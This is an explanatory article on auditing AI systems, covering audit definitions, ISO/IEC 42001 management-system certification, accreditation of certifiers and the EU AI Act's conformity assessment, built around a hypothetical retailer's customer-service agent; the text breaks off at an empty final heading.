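# Auditing AI Systems: Audit Standards and the Certification of Auditors

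## What it means to audit an AI system

An AI audit systematically examines an AI system, or the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The practice comes from older fields such as accounting and factory inspection, where people who cannot check for themselves rely on an auditor who has. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, and reported racial bias in its scores. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) counts this among the cases that led to calls for auditing AI generally. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, provides for conformity assessment of high-risk AI systems, which includes audits among other checks.

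### Auditing AI and auditing with AI

A furniture retailer might buy access to a large language model from an AI developer and build a customer-service agent on it. The agent reads customers' questions, looks up their orders, quotes the returns policy and can issue refunds up to a limit. Auditing AI, in this case, means examining the agent, the underlying model, or how the retailer runs the agent. If the retailer's internal auditors use an AI tool to search a year of supplier invoices for duplicates, they are auditing with AI. They are examining the invoices and using the AI as a tool, much as they would use a spreadsheet, so they learn nothing about the customer-service agent.

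People confuse auditing AI agents with using AI agents to audit, partly because the two share a name. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, describe two practices that are both coming to be called "auditing agentic AI". In one, independent reviewers examine an organisation's AI agents. In the other, assurance departments use their own agents to test controls continuously, checking every transaction instead of a sample.

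Training courses add to the confusion between auditing AI and using AI to audit. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, markets its *AI-Enabled Internal Audit Certificate Program* as "an AI audit certification", but the programme mostly teaches auditors to use AI in planning, fieldwork and reporting. To show that the "AI audit market" is growing, the course page cites a survey in which 39% of internal auditors said they use AI. The IIA's *Auditing with AI* has "Governance, Ethics & Oversight" in its subtitle but covers use cases and prompt writing. The IIA also runs a course that teaches the assessment of AI projects, but someone choosing from the catalogue by title might not recognise the difference. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, tests both skills in one exam, with 21% of the weight on using AI in audit work, according to its candidate guide. The Chartered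 IIA's *AI – Beyond prompting*, a British course held in August 2026, makes the distinction clearer by listing "user" and "auditor" as separate roles that an internal audit team can have towards AI.

The two activities overlap when an auditor uses one language model to check another. An auditor with ten thousand of the agent's conversations to check will probably have a model read them, and if that model belongs to the same family as the agent, it may well miss the same faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat this as a problem of correlation. Let the agent and the auditing model each miss a given fault with probability *p*, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss it is then *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.2, this is 4% if the misses are independent, 12% if ρ is 0.5, and 20% if ρ is 1, when the auditing model catches nothing the agent missed. A panel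 of *n* such auditors is equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 a hundred copies are equivalent to slightly fewer than two independent auditors. These formulas are standard statistics, but the correlation between real models' misses has to be measured, and Ghanem and Al-Bander's own calculation for same-family auditors uses an assumed value.

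### The five parts of an audit

The most general definition of an audit comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. Its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) define an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and determining how far the audit criteria are met. This definition implies five parts: an object, criteria, evidence, an auditor and a report.

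An audit needs a defined scope. An audit of "the retailer's AI" could cover the model, the agent or the department that looks after it, and readers of the report need to know which. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes how Wilson and colleagues limited their 2021 audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics to a single product and stated what they had left out.

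Criteria are the requirements against which the auditor compares the evidence. They can come from a law, a standard, a contract or the company's own policy. "The agent states the current returns policy correctly" is a usable criterion, but "the agent treats customers fairly" is too vague until somebody decides what counts as unfair. ISO expects auditors who work separately to reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances, which they are unlikely to do with criteria as vague as the second one.

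Evidence for the retailer's agent would include conversation logs, test results, configuration files and interviews with staff. Some of it may not exist, for example if no one kept the logs. Verma and colleagues use "auditability" for the conditions that make an audit possible, such as documentation, traceable data and access to logs. Evidence may also be open to tampering. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade it by who could have altered it unnoticed. The agent's own account of what it did ranks lowest, followed by logs that only its provider controls, and records produced inside tamper-resistant hardware rank highest. Ghanem and Al-Bander also warn that an authentic record can be incomplete, like a log that nobody altered but that stopped recording halfway through each long conversation.

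ISO distinguishes the auditor, who conducts the audit, from a technical expert, who supplies knowledge to the audit team but does not act as an auditor. This matters for AI because the team member who understands language models may not be the one who signs the conclusion.

An audit report first presents findings, each of which compares evidence with a criterion and records whether it is met, and then a conclusion, which gives the overall result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They want reports to state the conditions under which their conclusions stop holding.

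### Whose auditor, and what kind of check

ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation being audited. In a first-party audit, the organisation audits itself or has someone do it on its behalf. A second-party audit is done by someone with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer. A third-party audit is done by an independent auditing organisation or a public authority. The retailer's own audit department could examine the agent (first party). The retailer could try to audit the developer that sells it the model (second party), though a furniture company will have little leverage over a large AI developer. Or it could bring in an outside firm (third party).

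Internal auditors can see nearly everything, but Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) note in *Auditing large language models* that they may collude with the people they audit, and that managers may ignore recommendations that threaten the business. External auditors are more credible but usually see less, and they may not be fully independent either. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade auditors' independence from 0 to 3, and reserve the top grade for auditors who are appointed and paid by someone other than the audited company and have enforceable rights of access. An outside firm paid by the company it audits falls short of that grade, and they say most third-party algorithmic audits today are of this kind.

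Much of what is called AI auditing is evaluation, which tests what a model or system does. If a tester asks the agent 100 questions about returns and it answers 94 correctly, that score is a measurement. It becomes audit evidence when an auditor compares it with a requirement, such as 98 correct answers, and reports that the agent falls short. Red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a system misbehave, can also provide audit evidence. A red team that persuades the agent to refund a sofa nobody bought has found an important problem, but it has not examined the agent against a full set of criteria. If it finds no problems, the testers may just not have thought of the right attacks. Brundage and colleagues add verification, by which they mean confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power used in training. An audit can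 draw on all three methods.

### Three audits of one agent

Mökander and colleagues proposed auditing language models at three levels: the governance of the company that develops the model, the model itself before release, and each application built on it. The retailer's agent shows why an audit at one level cannot replace an audit at another.

A model audit examines the model after training, before anyone adapts it to a task. The auditor looks at the training data, the model's performance on benchmarks, whether it leaks personal information and how easily a hostile prompt can steer it. A retailer's agent built on a model that passes may still give one customer's address to another if the retailer's order-lookup tool accepts any order number without checking who is asking. The model's auditors would not find this flaw because they have never seen the tool.

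An audit of the whole system examines the agent as customers use it, including its instructions, the policy documents it retrieves, the order database, the refund tool and the hand-over to human staff. The auditor can pose as a customer, enter a neighbour's order number and see the agent disclose the neighbour's address. Davis and colleagues find the same principle in aerospace, where auditors use system-level tests to look for system-level faults. But a system audit covers only the system as it was during the tests. Suppose the developer installs a new version of the model two months later and the agent starts promising refunds that the policy excludes. The audit will not have shown that nobody at the retailer is responsible for re-testing the agent. The auditor may also miss a defect in the model that no test conversation triggered. Brundage and colleagues therefore hold that an audit of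 a downstream company is fully credible only if the model the company builds on has also been audited.

An audit of the organisation would catch the missing re-test. It covers who approves changes to the agent, who reads the complaints, what the contract with the developer provides and what happens if the developer withdraws the model. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial technology start-up, lost access to Anthropic's Claude models without warning. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and the firm's only recourse was a Google Form. Yet an auditor of the organisation could find every procedure in place and still not learn that the agent misquotes the returns policy one time in twenty.

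Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about the whole after examining only a part. One published example, cited by Davis and colleagues, is a 2025 study by DeGrave and colleagues that set out to audit systems for classifying melanomas but measured only the performance of the models. Davis and colleagues also cite a count by Rismani and colleagues in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target the model and 3% target the full system.

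The example involves two organisations, the model's developer and the retailer, and it is easy to audit the wrong one. Mökander and colleagues propose a governance audit of the developer. They considered extending it to downstream companies but decided that this would be too hard because so many scattered firms build on these models. Brundage and colleagues also exclude companies that only deploy what others have built. Under either scheme, auditors would not examine the retailer's management, even though the retailer alone is responsible for the missing re-test.

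### The chain of trust

Suppose the retailer wants a certificate to show its customers. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) gives the standard definition of certification as a third-party attestation about "products, processes, systems or persons". The audit is the examination that may lead to this attestation.

A stranger has some reason to trust a certificate because a chain of organisations backs it. First, a committee at a body such as ISO writes a standard. An auditor then compares the retailer's practice with the standard and reports what matches and what does not. The auditor works for a certification body, which uses the report to decide whether to issue a certificate. An accreditation body checks the certification body. *Certification Body Accreditation*, from the British accreditation body UKAS, describes accreditation as showing that a certification body is technically competent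 to audit and certify. *Exploring Accreditation Standards*, from JASANZ, the counterpart in Australia and New Zealand, describes monitoring throughout a five-year term.

At the top of the chain, accreditation bodies recognise one another's work so that a certificate from one country can count in another. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation used to manage this system together. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaced both on 1 January 2026, according to its own announcement (2026). ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, a page from an American accreditation body, describes it as the only international body in charge of these recognition arrangements.

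Everyone above the auditor in this chain checks competence and procedure, and would not normally test the customer-service agent. Their checks support trust in the auditor's work but cannot fix gaps in the standard. If the standard does not require checking who is asking about an order, the auditor, certification body and accreditation body can all do their work properly while the agent keeps giving out addresses. A buyer also has to check that the chain exists, because a firm can issue certificates without accreditation.

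The rules for a certification body depend on what it certifies. In the retailer's case, "certified" could refer to the organisation, the agent or the auditor. A body that certifies the policies, roles and processes by which the retailer governs its AI falls under ISO/IEC 17021-1, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of management systems* (2015). (IEC is ISO's sister organisation for electrical and electronic standards.) A body that certifies the agent itself falls under ISO/IEC 17065, *Requirements for bodies certifying products, processes and services* (2012). A body that certifies the auditor should follow ISO/IEC 17024, *General requirements for bodies operating certification of persons* (2026), which is based on assessing a person's competence and reassessing it periodically.

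None of these can substitute for another. A retailer with a certified management system may run an uncertified AI agent, and a certified person may do a careless audit. The main addition to ISO/IEC 17024 in its March 2026 edition is a clause on artificial intelligence, but it covers how certification bodies use AI in certifying people, not whether those people can audit AI.

### How much of this exists in practice

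A review by Davis and colleagues, published in August 2026, gives some idea of how closely research on AI audits matches the description above. They looked for audits that examine system integration, meaning how an AI system's components fit together and how they fit with their surroundings and with other AI systems. They excluded work that only uses AI as a tool to evaluate something else. They started with 4,259 documents, including duplicates, and kept 58.

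Of those 58 documents, 65.5% proposed or conceptualised a way of auditing instead of applying an existing one. Together they contained more than 28 approaches and aimed to assess 33 qualities, from robustness to trust. Over half named no explicit auditor role. Nearly three quarters took an internal approach, and fewer than 5% cited an established standard or certification. Davis and colleagues compare this with aerospace, where auditors are external and independent, follow a standard, and test at the level where the fault would occur. The 58 documents met the last condition, because selection required it, but mostly failed the other two. Davis and colleagues judge that they look more like evaluations than formal audits.

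The figure of under 5% shows that researchers designing AI audits rarely built on a standard, but it cannot show that standards were lacking. The review excluded standards from ISO and from the IEEE, the engineers' association. Its searches date from November 2024, when the AI Act had been in force for less than four months, and they ran mainly through academic databases, which pick up little of what audit firms do for clients. Timing can hardly explain, however, why audit proposals did not say who should carry out the audit.

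Organisations disagree about who should supply the auditors and the criteria, and their positions fall into five groups. Standards bodies and the certification industry want to certify how an organisation manages its AI, chiefly under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems. Others want to certify the AI product itself, as regulators already require for many goods that can injure people. Accountants and internal auditors argue that their professions already have the necessary independence rules and practices for handling evidence, and can learn the technology. Brundage and colleagues want specialist auditors with deep access to the non-public workings of the companies that build the most capable models. The fifth group doubts that any of these approaches will be adequate while the audited company chooses and pays the auditor.

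## The case for certifying how an organisation manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, was published in December 2023. It sets requirements for the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to govern its AI. ISO/IEC 42006 followed in July 2025, with rules for the bodies that certify organisations to that standard. Both came from SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on artificial intelligence.

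Supporters point out that AI systems change quickly. An audit of the retailer's agent may be out of date within weeks, but the retailer's procedure for approving changes will probably last for years. If an auditor has confirmed that the retailer re-tests the agent after every change, customers have some protection against faults in versions that no auditor has seen. Sartoretto (2025), in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, makes this argument for the Standards Council of Canada, which accredits certification bodies there. Sartoretto writes that a structure of policies, roles, risk controls and continual improvement "supports consistent outcomes over time".

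One certificate can also cover many systems, including those an organisation buys. Suppose the retailer also uses AI to forecast demand, screen job applicants and write product descriptions. Separate audits of all four systems would each review many of the same staff, supplier contracts and complaint procedures, which a management-system audit can review once.

Certification bodies already audit information security in the same way under ISO/IEC 27001. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reports 96,709 certificates for that standard, covering 179,877 sites. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clause structure, so a company can extend its existing system. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK, a supply-chain company with an AI assistant called Sidekick, compared the new requirements with its existing management systems and reused its information-security processes for data and cybersecurity.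 A certification body may audit both systems in one visit if its report keeps the AI part identifiable. The number of ISO/IEC 27001 certificates is good evidence that companies will pay for this kind of audit and that their customers accept it, but not that the audits prevent security breaches.

BSI, the British national standards body, fears a "wild west" of unchecked providers if certification bodies have no common rules. BSI (2025) says that hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance, many of which also develop AI, and that qualified auditors are scarce. It also cites its own survey, in which 63% of senior leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them. But ISO/IEC 42001 certification validates how a company manages its AI tools, not the tools themselves, so the survey supports product testing at least as much as it supports this certification.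 BSI also has a commercial interest, because it sells the standard, training in it, pre-certification assessments and the certification itself.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The requirements run from clause 4 to clause 10 and follow a cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting. Under clause 4, the retailer works out which of its activities the management system will cover and its role in relation to each AI system. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) lists provider, producer and customer among the possible roles. Under clause 5, top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.

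Clause 6 contains most of what is specific to AI. It requires the retailer to assess the risks of its AI, decide how to treat them and set objectives. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a certified organisation with an AI agent must at least have written down that the system takes actions. The retailer must therefore record that its agent can issue refunds as well as answer questions.

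The retailer must also assess the agent's impact on people, which can differ greatly from the risk to the business. If the agent discloses a customer's address, the retailer may face a fine and some bad publicity, but a violent former partner may use the address to find the customer. An organisation that assessed only its own risks could reasonably rank this fault below a refund error that costs it money every day.

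The remaining clauses make the plans part of routine work. Clause 7 covers resources, training and documents, and clause 8 covers carrying out the plans. Clause 9 requires the retailer to monitor the results, audit itself and have management review the whole system, and clause 10 requires it to correct what has gone wrong.

Annex A adds a list of controls, which are specific measures for treating risks. According to *LAAF* (2026), they concern policy, roles, impact assessment, the AI life cycle, data, transparency and relationships with third parties. The retailer compares its own measures with this list and writes a "statement of applicability", which names the controls it applies and gives reasons for leaving others out. *ISO 42001 Explained*, by the German certification body DQS, describes three further annexes. One offers guidance on the controls, another covers possible objectives and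 sources of risk, and the third covers use in different sectors.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not set a minimum level of performance for the AI, such as a limit on how often the agent may misquote the returns policy. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes that the standard leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. One retailer could tolerate an error in every twenty answers and another an error in every thousand, and both could conform to it.

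### From application to certificate

ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for AI to the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1. India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) prints the clauses of both standards in a checklist for applicants, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, dated April 2026. Together, the clauses describe an audit from the client's application to the possible loss of its certificate.

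When it applies, the retailer proposes a scope and tells the certification body about its sites, its outsourced processes and any consultant who helped build the management system. It may propose to certify its management of the customer-service agent but leave out the tool that screens job applicants. The certification body must make sure the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI systems it covers. It must also check that the retailer's risk assessment deals with services from outside the scope, such as the developer's model.

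Before the audit, the certification body asks whether the retailer will withhold anything as confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certification body decides it cannot audit the retailer properly without that material, the audit cannot go ahead until the two sides agree on access. The rule therefore gives auditors a reason to refuse a job, but no general right to inspect a model's internals.

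**Audit time.** Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006 sets the time for an audit, and ISO (2025) lists the annex as normative, which means that certification bodies must follow it. The starting point is the number of people whose work affects the AI management system. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, from an American accounting firm, publishes figures that it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006. Some of them are:

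| People working on AI | Producer | Developer or provider | User | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 days | 3.5 days | 3.5 days | 6.5 days |
| 16–25 | 7 days | 4.5 days | 4.5 days | 9.5 days |
| 46–65 | 10 days | 7 days | 7 days | 13 days |
| 126–175 | 13 days | 9 days | 9 days | 17.5 days |

Suppose the retailer has 12 people who work on its AI full time and 16 who spend half their hours on it. Sensiba converts part-time work into full-time equivalents, so the headcount is 12 + (16 × 0.5) = 20. Sensiba describes a producer as responsible for designing, developing, testing and deploying products or services that use AI, which fits a retailer that built its own agent. For a producer of this size, the table gives seven auditor-days. It would give four and a half if the certification body classified the retailer as only a user of someone else's model.

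Headcount is a rough guide to how much there is to examine. Twenty people can run an agent that talks to a million customers or one that sorts internal mail, and the table gives the same number of days for both. ISO/IEC 17021-1 partly corrects for this by requiring certification bodies to consider complexity, risk, outsourcing, the number of sites and the results of earlier audits. They may divide the days among the auditors but may not cut the calculated total. Travel does not count towards the total, and any time needed to follow up failures is added to it.

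The certification body picks a team whose combined expertise covers the retailer's technology and line of business, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets detailed requirements for the auditors' competence. The retailer learns the names in advance and can object to a member, but the certification body has to change the team only if the objection is valid.

In stage 1, the auditors study how the retailer has designed its management system. They read the AI policy, the risk assessment and the other required documents, and judge whether the retailer is ready for a full audit. The *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, a British certification body, says that the visit usually takes two days. The auditors write a report, which the certification body reviews before deciding whether to continue. If the auditors find serious gaps, the retailer can close them before stage 2, or the certification body can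 postpone that stage.

In stage 2, the auditors check whether the retailer does what its documents describe. Suppose its policy requires a re-test after every change of model, but the records show three changes and only one re-test. The auditors report a nonconformity (a failure to meet a stated requirement) and give their evidence. They are not allowed to suggest its cause or a solution, because that would be consultancy.

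Auditors must conduct interviews, observe processes, and review documents and records, all on a sample basis. They may use other methods, but this list does not require them to ask the agent any questions.

People who did not take part in the audit decide whether to grant the certificate. A nonconformity is major if it puts in doubt whether the management system can achieve its intended results. The certification body must first verify that the retailer has corrected any major nonconformity, but for a minor one it can accept a plan to correct it. If it cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2 before recommending certification.

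**Surveillance and recertification.** A certificate normally lasts three years. If the retailer receives one in March 2027, the auditors must return for a surveillance audit by March 2028 and again during the second year. These visits cover complaints, earlier nonconformities, changes and the retailer's internal audits, but need not cover the whole system. A full recertification audit follows before the certificate expires in March 2030. In an early example of this cycle, Amazon Web Services, the cloud-computing company, announced its certification in November 2024 and completed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

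Between visits, the retailer must report anything that may affect the management system's ability to meet the standard. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include new owners, new key managers and major changes to the management system. They do not include a new version of the model behind the agent, even though it could change every answer the agent gives. The certification body relies on the retailer's own procedures to manage such a change, as the argument about lasting processes implies. If those procedures fail in April, the auditors may not find out until the following March, unless a complaint prompts a short-notice visit.

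The certification body must suspend a certificate if the retailer persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses the scheduled audits. A suspension usually lasts no more than six months. If the retailer has not solved the problem in the time allowed, the certification body withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope to exclude the failing part. Harm to a customer is grounds for suspension only if it came from a serious or persistent failure of the management system.

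### Conflicts of interest

A certification body that advised the retailer on its management system would later be judging its own advice. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bans certification bodies from offering management-system consultancy, and ISO/IEC 42006 also bans them from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. They may not give company-specific advice or recommend particular solutions, including AI products. They also may not carry out the client's internal audits, and ISO/IEC 42006 specifies that calling the work an "inspection" or "assessment" does not exempt it from this ban.

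They may teach courses that are open to the public, as long as the content is generic. An auditor can tell a class that companies should re-test AI systems after a change, but cannot draw up the retailer's re-testing plan. They may also visit a client before the audit to settle its scope and check that the client is ready. Such a visit comes close to advice, because a client who hears that it is not ready learns something about what to fix. ISO/IEC 42006 therefore forbids any such activity that leads to advice or serves to shorten the audit.

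Other rules cover less direct connections. If a consultancy with ties to the certification body has advised the retailer, the usual remedy is for the body to wait two years before certifying it. The same wait applies to an individual auditor who has consulted for the retailer. A certification body may not suggest that certification will be easier or cheaper with a particular consultancy. For ISO/IEC 42001, it may hire individual auditors but may not outsource audits to another organisation.

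These rules separate advice from judgement, but the retailer still chooses the certification body and pays its fees. ISO/IEC 17021-1 treats this as a risk for the certification body to manage by evaluating its sources of income and showing that commercial pressure does not affect its decisions.

### How far accreditation has spread

ANAB, the American accreditation body, opened its programme for ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2024. ANSI, its parent organisation, reports in *ISO/IEC 42001* that the programme received 15 applications in its first months. Corporate Compliance Insights names Schellman, a compliance firm in Florida, as the first body ANAB accredited, in 2024. Canada's first was MHM Advisory, in 2025. In September 2025, UKAS had seven certification bodies close to accreditation and 12 more working on their applications.

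The list has grown since then. DEKRA (2025), part of a German testing group, announced its accreditation by ANAB in November, and DQS (2026) followed in February. BSI was the first to receive accreditation from UKAS, the British accreditation body, according to BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026), and LRQA has also received it. By March, BSI (2026) held accreditations from the American, British and Dutch bodies. The accounting firm Aprio was accredited in July, according to O'Bannon's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026). These announcements name seven accredited bodies, but the total is probably much higher, given how many had applied.

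Nobody seems to publish an official worldwide total of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and ISO's figures for 2024 do not include the standard. A recent estimate comes from *Among the Giants* (2026), an October announcement by the Malaysian technology company Aventra Group that it was among fewer than 400 certified organisations. Aventra gives no source for the number and has a reason to make its certificate look rare. Even if the real figure were several times higher, it would be a small fraction of the 96,709 certificates for information security. *LAAF* calls the evidence on adoption "thin" because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025.

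Accreditation started before ISO/IEC 42006 was ready, so the earliest certification bodies qualified under the general rules or a draft. Accreditation bodies can still choose whether to require the published standard, because under its scope note, as given in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006*, it only "can be used" as a basis for accreditation.

Several accreditation bodies have adopted ISO/IEC 42006. Canada's council assesses all new applicants against the published edition and is moving its first accredited body to it. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists the standard among its requirements for certification bodies, and applicants using the Indian checklist are asked to show compliance clause by clause. None of the three gives a date by which every existing certification body must comply. In September 2025, UKAS described its programme as accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1 and did not mention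 ISO/IEC 42006. BSI, on a page that sells the standard, tells certification bodies that compliance is "now necessary" but also gives no date.

A common deadline would normally come from the global body that coordinates accreditation. A mandatory document described by ANSI gave certification bodies until 31 March 2026 to change over to the equivalent rules on information security, ISO/IEC 27006-1. In October 2025, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2025) listed planned transition documents for the standards on quality management, environmental management and the certification of persons, but not for ISO/IEC 42006. A buyer cannot tell from the word "accredited" alone which rules an auditor followed, and should therefore ask the certification body.

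### Certified management and badly behaved AI

The main objection to this approach is that a certified organisation can still run an AI system that behaves badly. If nobody at the retailer thought to test for the address leak, the agent could keep disclosing addresses while the certificate remained valid.

Supporters reply that the certificate was never meant to cover products or legal compliance, and the rules support them. ANSI states that ISO/IEC 42001 "does not certify products or services". Under ISO/IEC 42006, every certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Certification bodies must have insurance or similar cover, but only for damage from failures of organisational duties, and a note excludes product liability. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a management-system audit is not an audit of legal compliance. *Self-Certification of High-Risk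 AI Systems*, a January 2026 paper, concludes that certification does not automatically mean compliance with the EU's AI Act. European standards bodies are writing a separate quality management standard for the Act.

The reply is only a partial defence, because auditors must also determine whether the management system is effective and has achieved its objectives. If the retailer's objectives include keeping addresses private and the agent discloses them every week, the auditors have grounds for a nonconformity. But they have to learn of the disclosures first, and the retailer wrote its own objectives. If it chose "answer 90% of queries within a minute", the agent could meet that objective while still disclosing addresses.

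Certified companies do not always describe their certificates as narrowly as the rules do. Genesys, a software company, is careful to say in *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, its page for customers, that certification demonstrates the application of management principles and controls. *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control* (Lagonsin, 2026), a report on a South Korean maker of biometric door locks and readers, likewise explains that the standard assesses how an organisation governs AI and not how well a product performs. AWS helpfully names the four services that its original certificate covered, but it also refers to "AWS services that are certified", as if the auditors had certified the services themselves.

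Some companies make stronger claims. Integral Ad Science, an advertising technology company, says in *IAS Achieves ISO 42001:2023 Recertification for AI Management System* (2026) that its certification shows that its use of AI is "safe, responsible and transparent". In *SA's first ISO-certified CX provider for AI*, von Maltitz (2026), chief executive of 1Stream, a South African company that sells AI voice agents, asks whether businesses can trust the AI that speaks to their customers and offers the certificate as independent verification. Aventra tells clients that they can "entirely bypass" months of vendor review. A client who followed this advice with the retailer's agent would skip the test that might reveal the address leak.

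Advisers and trade bodies use similar language. *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust*, from the accounting and advisory firm BDO, says the requirements help ensure that an AI system is "fair, transparent, secure, and accountable". BMTA's notice of BSI's accreditation describes the framework as "ensuring systems are safe". So some promoters of the standards make claims that the standards themselves do not.

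ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certification bodies to prohibit clients, by contract, from implying that a management-system certificate covers a product or service, and to act on misleading references. The bodies can demand a correction, suspend the certificate or publish the offence. They also check how clients use the certificate at each surveillance audit. A phrase such as "our use of AI is safe" is hard to police, however, because it can refer to the company's management or to its product, and customers will probably assume it means the product.

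Some accreditation bodies accept that certifying management is not enough where the stakes are high. Canada's council ran a pilot in which it assessed organisations against a draft of ISO/IEC 42001 and also reviewed individual AI products and services. According to Sartoretto, the pilot showed that the standard is "intentionally general" and that in riskier settings it needs a companion scheme for the sector, with testable criteria and rules for sampling. Food safety programmes already work this way. For the retailer, such a scheme could require auditors to enter a neighbour's order number and see what the agent discloses.

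## The case for certifying the AI product itself

If the retailer's agent gives a customer's address to a violent former partner, the retailer's good testing policy hardly matters to the customer. Supporters of product certification therefore want somebody to test the system itself before it reaches the public, and to keep it off the market if it fails. European law already treats pacemakers this way. The manufacturer must have sound internal procedures, and an outside body also examines the device's design and test evidence.

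Product tests also give more definite findings than reviews of procedures. For example, an auditor can enter a neighbour's order number and see whether the system reveals the address. Because a language model's answers can vary, the auditor should repeat the test. A second auditor can also run it and compare the results. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit does not have to include any such test.

Small buyers have the most to gain from product certification. A shop that buys a ready-made agent has neither the staff nor the access to examine it, and if 500 shops buy the same agent, one certification could replace 500 inspections by non-experts. But that certification would cover the agent as sold, and each shop connects the agent to its own order database. In the retailer's case, the address leak came from the order-lookup tool, so a test of the agent alone would have missed it. A useful product certificate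 has to cover the whole system that customers use, which makes it harder to share among buyers.

The argument is stronger for AI systems that take actions. Schellman, which sells audits of AI agents, argues that a developer can correct a static model's mistake at the next retraining, while an agent's wrong action may set off further actions in connected systems. The firm has an interest in saying so, but the retailer's refund tool supports its argument, because the money has left the account by the time anyone reads the log.

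### Which systems the EU requires providers to assess

The EU's AI Act is the largest attempt to apply product law to AI. Most of its duties for high-risk systems fall on the "provider", the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs third-party assessment under an EU safety law listed in Annex I. It can also be high-risk because it serves a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

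The retailer's customer-service agent falls into neither group. The retailer or its supplier must make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system, but nobody has to carry out a conformity assessment. The tool that screens the retailer's job applicants is high-risk because screening applicants is a listed use.

| System | Who assesses conformity | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
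| Customer-service agent | Nobody | – |
| Job-applicant screening, exam marking, credit scoring and most other Annex III uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system, harmonised standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system, harmonised standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
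| AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and other Annex I, Section A products | Whoever that product's own law names, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

The Act therefore requires what auditors would call a first-party audit for seven of the eight areas in Annex III. The provider of the screening tool checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed and monitors the tool as documented. The requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. A CE mark on a hiring tool doesn't by itself show that an outsider has examined it. If a notified body took part in the conformity assessment, its identification number follows the mark.

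According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers limited third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers have their experience in product safety, and a hiring tool poses different kinds of risk. That describes the certifiers fairly, but the limit means the Act only partly adopts the case for product certification. A rejected applicant cannot see the screening tool's documentation and has to trust the assessment of a company with a strong incentive to pass its own product.

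Lawmakers narrowed the Annex I group further in 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, excludes AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that stops lift doors closing on a passenger would still be a safety component, but software that shortens the wait for the lift usually would not. The omnibus also took machinery, one of the standard examples of product certification, out of the Act's main procedure. The European Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

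Even for products that remain in Annex I, Section A, high-risk status does not by itself require assessment by a notified body. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. The omnibus keeps that option if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or official "common specifications" covering all the Act's requirements for the AI system. Biometric providers face a similar condition. Fewer systems will therefore need an outside assessor as European committees finish their standards.

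### Inside a notified body's examination

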